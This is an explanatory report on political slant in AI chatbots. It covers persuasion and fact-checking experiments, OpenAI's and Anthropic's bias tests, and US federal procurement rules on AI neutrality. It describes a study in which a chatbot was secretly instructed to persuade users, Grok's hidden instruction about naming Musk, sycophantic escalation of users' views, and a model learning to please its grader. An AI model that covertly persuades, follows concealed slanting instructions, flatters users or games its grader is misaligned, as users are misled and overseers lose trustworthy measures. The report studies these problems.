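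Warning people before they talk to the chatbot seems to work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked ChatGPT to argue 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The people who were warned also wrote more and argued back more.

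Most of the persuasive effect remained after this warning. Because ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' view, the warning also made people less likely to accept a correction. When a politician tells supporters that chatbots are biased, they may dismiss accurate answers as well as slanted ones.

Fisher's experiment provides limited evidence about current products because it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the researchers told the model which position to take on particular topics. The results are better evidence of what a company could do with a hidden instruction than of what an ordinary chatbot does without one.

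### When the chatbot checks the news

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking bots from GPT-5.1. One had instructions to reflect left-leaning views and searched left-leaning news outlets, while the other did the same with right-leaning views and outlets. Both had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. In the first experiment, 412 Americans used both bots to check political headlines. In the second, another 293 people chose one of the two bots.

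Most people chose the bot that matched their politics, but liberals did so more often than conservatives. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75% of moderates, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The menu listed examples of the outlets each bot would use but did not describe either bot as liberal or conservative.

The left-leaning bot correctly labelled 90–91% of false headlines and 88–91% of true ones. The right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate, at 85–91% and 80–86%. People rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after using a bot, and these were the average changes:

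| Headline | Bot's verdict | Bot assigned | Bot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. The chatbot's politics had a much smaller effect. In the first experiment, people who saw the chatbot as politically distant from them gained less trust in true headlines that were unwelcome to their side. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

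In this setting, a slanted bot could mislead people more through its mistakes than through its tone. A conservative who chose the right-leaning bot would get a wrong or undecided verdict on 14–20 of every 100 true headlines, compared with 9–12 from the other bot. The difference could be larger for a bot that did not have to consult fact-checkers. The changes in participants' ratings may overstate what would happen outside the experiment, because participants had to question a bot about every headline and then immediately rate the headline again.

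### From experiments to ordinary use

Most of the persuasion experiments share this weakness. Researchers choose the topic, and participants have to discuss it, usually with a chatbot they didn't choose. In ordinary use, people might never start a conversation that could change their minds.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had a normal chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

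| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was weak partly because 40% of the users in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not added an economics story and suggested topics to the app after five weeks. But even people who received the hidden arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Those arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open-persuasion group.

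Users rated the chatbot with the hidden instruction as slightly more biased than the normal one, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that slanted its chatbot more strongly might persuade more people but also lose more users.

This study is the best evidence so far on whether laboratory effects carry over to ordinary use, but it tested a secret campaign on one issue. A general political slant would appear in any answer about politics, not only when a conversation offered a suitable opening. Such answers are still a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 6% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.5% concerned elections or voting.

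Laboratory effects also fade over time. Most of the experiments measured opinions within minutes, and when researchers contacted people again a month later, well over half of the effect had usually gone. Repeated use of the same chatbot might offset this, but weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no sign of a growing effect.

Someone deciding between two presidential candidates has seen years of news coverage and advertising, and a few slanted paragraphs from a chatbot add little to that. A slanted description of a little-known candidate could matter more, because voters who rely on a chatbot may see no other. In a New York Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor asked Claude which ones best matched his values, and filled out his whole ballot in less than half an hour. A Baltimore voter checked some of Claude's links,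 but still spent only an hour on research that had once taken him about 20 hours.

Finally, people choose their own chatbots. If conservatives avoid a chatbot they consider left-wing, its slant will mostly reach people who already agree with it. Those people can't shift much further left, as Biden's supporters showed in Potter's experiment. Sycophancy may have a similar effect. Both could make voters more confident in the opinions they already hold, which a test that measures only whether people change sides would miss.

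### When a small effect could matter

Suppose a state has 5 million voters and 8% of them, the same share as US adults in Pew's October survey, ask a chatbot about the election. If they all use the same model and its slant makes one in a hundred of them switch from the Republican to the Democrat, 4,000 people change their vote. The gap between the candidates shifts by 8,000 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. If 21% of voters use the model, as the broader AP-NORC figure might suggest, the gap shifts by 0.42 points. A few elections are close enough for a shift of that size to change the winner.

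The direction in which people switch matters as much as how many switch. If half of the 4,000 switched the other way because they used a chatbot with the opposite slant, the result of the election would not change. Newspapers with different politics can offset each other in this way. If one model answers a large share of voters, or several competing models all lean the same way, the slant is not offset and could affect many contests at once.

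Experiments of the usual size would probably miss an effect just big enough to decide a very close election. To have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference in a yes-or-no vote, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. The experiments on natural conversations and hidden persuasion were far smaller. Their results make large effects from ordinary slant unlikely, but they could have missed a small one that would decide a close race.

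## How do developers and the US government define and test neutrality?

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for political slant in late 2025. In December 2025, the US government told its agencies to require neutrality in their contracts for language models. All three had to define "neutral" in terms that testers could measure or agencies could enforce, and their definitions differ enough that the same answer can pass some and fail others.

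### OpenAI's test

OpenAI chose 100 topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural subjects such as parenting and gender roles. It wrote five questions on each, making about 500 prompts. One question is neutral, one leans mildly left, one leans mildly right, and two are emotionally charged. For example, the neutral question about the Mexican border covers its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

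OpenAI also wrote sample answers that followed its Model Spec, and used them to develop instructions for an LLM grader, GPT-5 Thinking. The grader looks for five kinds of bias. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of bias | What the grader looks for | Example about voter ID laws |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view on political grounds | Putting the user's phrase "election integrity" in scare quotes |
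| User escalation | Repeating the user's slant and making it stronger | The user calls the laws unfair, and the chatbot calls them an attack on democracy |
| Personal political expression | Giving a political opinion as the chatbot's own | "I think these laws are a mistake" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Favouring one side when the user did not ask for that | Four reasons against the laws and one in favour |
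| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a good reason | Refusing to explain what the laws require |

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The scoring is strict, and even OpenAI's sample answers did not score 0. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All four models were nearly objective on the neutral and mildly slanted questions and did worse on the charged ones. Their most common faults were giving opinions, covering one side more fully and escalating the user's language.

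The score measures how much bias an answer contains but not which side the bias favors. A model that always sided with Democrats could get the same score as one that sided with whoever was asking. OpenAI does report that charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did.

If a sycophantic model leans one point to the left by default and moves two points towards any angry user, an angry liberal would get an answer three points to the left, while an angry conservative would get one only one point to the right.

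However, the charged liberal and conservative questions differ in more than their political slant. In one published example, the liberal question includes the accusation that conservatives use "family values" to take away women's rights, while the conservative question is why young women have been "brainwashed" against having children. If the liberal questions are more provocative, they could produce the same gap in a model with no political lean.

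OpenAI's test leaves out answers that use web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. A chatbot could do well on the test and still recommend a candidate's plan based on a partisan website posing as local news, as ChatGPT did before the midterms. The test also covers mainly American questions in English, though OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere.

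### What "less than 0.01%" means

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes recipes, computer code and homework help, which are very unlikely to be politically biased.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of ChatGPT's responses are about politics. Out of a million responses, 10,000 would be political and fewer than 100 would show bias. Up to 1% of political responses could then be biased, a hundred times the published limit of 0.01% for all responses. If only 0.1% of responses were political, up to 10% of them could be biased. The published figure is consistent with a true rate close to either of these limits or far below them.

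The estimate also depends on what counts as a sign of bias. Even the sample answers scored above zero, so OpenAI must have set a threshold, but its post does not give it. Under the stricter scoring in the rerun of The Washington Post's test, most of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left. The rerun used a newer model and asked only about politics, so both results could be right.

### Anthropic's test

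Anthropic compares a model's responses to two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for voter ID laws and one against them. Its test has 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

An LLM grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges both responses in three ways. It rates even-handedness by comparing their depth, helpfulness and evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly here. The grader also records whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused either request.

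| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic considers the first four models about equally even-handed. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, while the Claude models, Grok and Llama had their usual ones. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, which may account for part of Claude's lead over GPT-5, although Gemini scored highest without a system prompt.

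A high rate of acknowledging opposing views is not always good, because someone who asks for a persuasive speech may not want it to include the other side's case. Llama acknowledged opposing views more often than Gemini but was by far the least even-handed of the six models, perhaps because it added caveats to one side's texts more than to the other's.

To check the grader, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same pairs. Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Opus 4.1's 94%. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

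These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs passed. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%). Graders can also agree because they share a weakness, such as language models' difficulty predicting which answers people will consider biased.

The test mostly covers American politics. It includes only one response to each request, so it would miss a slant that develops over a conversation. It also gives every topic equal weight, so a model that treated abortion unfairly but handled 149 minor topics well would still get an excellent score.

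### Training a model to be even-handed

Anthropic has trained its models on political even-handedness since early 2024, using a method it calls character training. The company writes descriptions of how it wants the model to behave, then uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit them. One description is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Another is that Claude should respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views.

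These descriptions can conflict. In one, Claude says that it is not its place to "push humans to challenge their perspectives" and that it should present objective data instead. But a user who believes that millions of people vote illegally needs data that challenge that belief. If training rewards Claude too strongly for not challenging people's views, it may become less willing to correct false ones.

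Anthropic also uses Claude's system prompt to instruct the model to avoid unsolicited opinions, use neutral terms and represent several views where there is no consensus. When asked, Claude should be able to describe each side's position in a way that side would accept. Anthropic says the prompt isn't foolproof but has found that it can make a substantial difference. In a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, readers also saw less slant when models were instructed to be neutral.

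A system prompt in the Claude app does not apply to other companies' products that use the model. Businesses that use Claude through the API may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A campaign group could therefore build a partisan chatbot on a model that scores 95% for even-handedness.

### Can companies grade themselves?

OpenAI chose the questions for its test, wrote the standard and the sample answers, supplied the grader and published the results. GPT-5 Thinking graded its own answers. A company in this position can make itself look good without cheating, by testing for faults it has already worked on. OpenAI also says it designed the test to help train its models. If it rewards a model for high scores from a particular grader, the scores will improve even if the model has only learned which answers that grader scores highly.

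The published results do not look like obvious favouritism, however. Anthropic ranked two competitors above its own models. OpenAI gave its worst score to o3, which members of the public judged to be strongly left-leaning in a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat its test or change the parts they object to. OpenAI published only a simplified version of its grading instructions and a few examples, so its scores are much harder to check.

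Publishing everything also lets developers train their models on the questions. An outside organisation could prevent this by publishing its method but keeping a fresh set of questions secret until the test is over. It would also need people from both parties to check a sample of the grader's decisions.

### Arguing both sides but choosing one

A model can help both sides equally well and still favour one when it has to choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, which uses paired requests, but came out well to the left on the Political Compass. Grok 4 was almost as even-handed, but on the Compass it was close to the centre on economics, about six points from Gemini.

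These results are compatible. A debating coach can prepare both teams equally well and still vote for one party, and most people would consider that coach fair. Users seldom make a chatbot choose between "agree" and "disagree", so defenders of paired tests can argue that helping both sides equally well matters more than any preference a questionnaire might elicit.

Chatbots make other choices for their users, though. When an answer has room for only two of ten studies, the chatbot has to choose which to include. An agent that sorts letters to a member of Congress may have to decide which ones count as extreme. A test of paired essays would not reveal a slant in either task, and questionnaire scores also poorly predict slant in other tasks.

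### The executive order and the two principles

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The White House's Office of Management and Budget explained how agencies should apply them in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

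Under the first principle, truth-seeking, a model asked for facts or analysis must be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas". Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

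The word "intentionally" greatly narrows the ban on encoded judgments. Much of the slant described so far may be unplanned, coming from pretraining text or from small preferences among raters. The clearest breach would be a secret instruction, such as the February 2025 instruction to Grok not to name Elon Musk as a source of misinformation. That instruction might have come under the second exception if xAI had displayed it to users.

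Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, notes that the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. The OMB memo omits the example when it states the principle.

### What vendors must show

Under OMB's memo, an agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
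- a summary of how the developer trained and tested it, such as a model card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that plans a riskier use, such as a chatbot for the public, can also request the system prompt, a description of the content filters, the results of tests for political bias, and details of any changes made to comply with another country's rules. The memo gives paired political prompts as one example of a bias test, so a vendor could submit results from a method like Anthropic's. The memo advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

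The memo sets no pass mark. It does not prohibit agencies from buying any particular model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. An agency could apparently buy a model with a mediocre bias score if the vendor supplied the documents and the agency was satisfied with them.

OMB tells agencies to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. One slanted answer would therefore not normally end a contract.

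The memo does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies that download a free open-source model don't have to impose the contract terms, but they should still check the model before using it.

### A stricter definition at the Energy Department

Agencies have some freedom in how they write the principles into contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause that requires an AI system not to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause covers unintended slant, so it is broader than the order's ban on intentional judgments. Users can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective.

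Contractors must test for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible. They must also check at least once a year that the system still complies, unless the government sets another schedule. If the department finds a material violation, it can send a written notice and set a deadline for correcting it. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department may withhold payment, stop using some of the system's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract.

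The clause has no numerical threshold for "systematically". If a model wrote slightly better essays for one side on 80 of 150 topics, the department and the contractor could reasonably disagree about whether it had violated the clause.

### The dispute over the GSA's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges government-wide contracts, took three attempts to write its own AI clause. The first draft, from March 2026, named DEI as a prohibited dogma. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, warned that this could count against companies that test their models for racial or gender bias, because officials might treat the tests as ideological.

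A second draft followed in June. The GSA removed the reference to DEI and agreed to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating a contract over it, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still considered the requirements unworkable. It argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague to turn into technical measures, and that no company can guarantee accurate answers from a system whose output depends partly on chance. Many contractors also build products on another company's model and cannot retrain it.

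The June draft would also have let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret unless it took action against a contractor. The trade group wanted the GSA to use widely accepted public tests and to ask only for "commercially reasonable efforts".

The objection to guarantees is convincing because even a well-designed model will sometimes produce a slanted answer, but it is a weaker argument against measuring how often that happens. The group is also right that contractors can't design a product to meet a standard they have never seen. The government has a good reason to keep the exact questions secret, but it could still publish its definitions and scoring rules.

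The GSA issued its final clause in the autumn, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause no longer bans encoding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias.

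Under this version, the government may still run automated tests for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that could cover almost any political statement. It can also suspend use of a model at any time, so a contractor that has made every reasonable effort could temporarily lose the government's business without having broken the contract. If the government terminates a contract because of a violation, the contractor pays at most 25% of the value of the affected order toward removing the system.

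### What is in force

The GSA issued its clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its existing purchasing rules before it finishes making new ones. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, says that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data.

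The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. Harper reports that compliance with the order and the OMB memo is mandatory, but that the military services and defence agencies can adapt the Pentagon's template wording to the risks of each purchase.

| Rule | Requirement on neutrality | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | Agencies buy only models that follow both principles | In force since July 2025 |
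| OMB memo M-26-04 | Agencies put the principles in contracts and collect documents from vendors | In force until December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise |
| Energy Department clause | The system does not systematically favour a side by default | In force since May 2026, where AI is a main part of the purchase |
| GSA clause | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, with possible government tests | In force since October 2026, with formal rulemaking to come |
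| Pentagon guidance | Buyers apply both principles with adaptable templates | Issued in October 2026 |

All of these rules concern what the government buys. None of them requires the public version of ChatGPT or Claude to be neutral.

### Protection from hidden partisanship, or pressure on speech

The case for the rules starts with the government's duty to serve everyone. Someone who asks a benefits agency's chatbot about a claim cannot switch to a rival agency. If the company behind the chatbot had hidden a political judgment in its instructions, the user and the agency might never notice. On this view, the government can reasonably ask for neutrality in the chatbots it buys, much as it expects its own staff to treat citizens of all political views alike. The order allows judgments that users can see, and companies remain free to sell partisan chatbots to private customers.

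Critics reply that the government is using its purchases to influence what companies build for everyone else. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and several other organisations made this argument in comments on the first GSA draft, which EFF (2026) calls an effort to "weaponize the federal procurement process". Developers often sell versions of the same model to the government and the public. If a company retrains that model to keep a federal contract, a student at home may get different answers too.

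The vagueness of the rules adds to this concern. The privacy group EPIC (2026) warned that undefined terms and government-run tests would let officials decide for themselves which models complied. A future Democratic administration could use the same wording to treat scepticism about climate policy as a dogma. The order also looks less neutral than its principles because it uses DEI, an idea associated with the left, as its example and names no idea associated with the right.

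The government has already put pressure on one developer. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, reports that Trump called Anthropic "woke" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. He later said he no longer saw the company as a security threat. The dispute was about military use rather than slanted answers, so it is not an example of these rules being applied, but it makes the fear of political retaliation easier to understand.

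The final GSA clause reduced some of these worries. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says it leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the EFF supports testing models for bias but objects to the phrase "ideological content", which she says people could interpret in very different ways.

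Both sides could be right about different parts of the rules. Requiring companies to disclose their system prompts and test results helps expose hidden partisanship and gives officials little control over what a model writes. Letting officials suspend a model because they consider its content ideological gives them much more control, especially if they don't have to publish their tests.

### One answer, different verdicts

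The same behaviour can be neutral under one of these definitions but not another. The table applies the published wording to four invented cases, though an agency or a grader could interpret some of that wording differently.

| Behaviour | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test | Executive order | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot amplifies the views of angry conservatives and angry liberals equally | Fails for escalation | Passes on even-handedness | Probably passes, because the user prompted the judgment | Unclear, because it takes sides but favours neither overall |
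| A chatbot regularly gives more reasons against voter ID laws than for them, though nobody intended this | Fails for asymmetric coverage | Depends on how it handles paired requests | Probably passes, because the slant is unintentional | Fails |
| A chatbot gives conservative answers because of an instruction that every user can see | Fails for asymmetric coverage | Depends on how it handles paired requests | Passes the ban on encoded judgments, because the user can see the instruction | Fails, unless the user asked for a conservative view |
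| A chatbot states that humans are the main cause of recent global warming | Passes | Passes if both sides get the same facts | Passes as truth-seeking | Should pass, but the wording is awkward |

A paired test can miss sycophancy. If a chatbot flatters both sides equally, its two responses match in depth and helpfulness, so the model looks fair. OpenAI's test would catch the problem because it evaluates each answer separately.

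The second case matters most for ordinary use. A vendor could truthfully tell an agency that it had encoded no partisan judgment, even if the agency's staff received one-sided summaries every day. The Energy Department's clause addresses this problem by applying to what the system does rather than what its makers intended.

The clause's breadth also causes the difficulty in the last case. The clause prohibits default answers that disadvantage "any" viewpoint, and a clear statement about the cause of global warming disadvantages the view that it is natural. The department presumably does not want false balance, since the clause also requires factual and accurate answers. But the department does not specify which requirement comes first when they conflict, so a cautious contractor might tell its chatbot to present both views of the cause as equally plausible.
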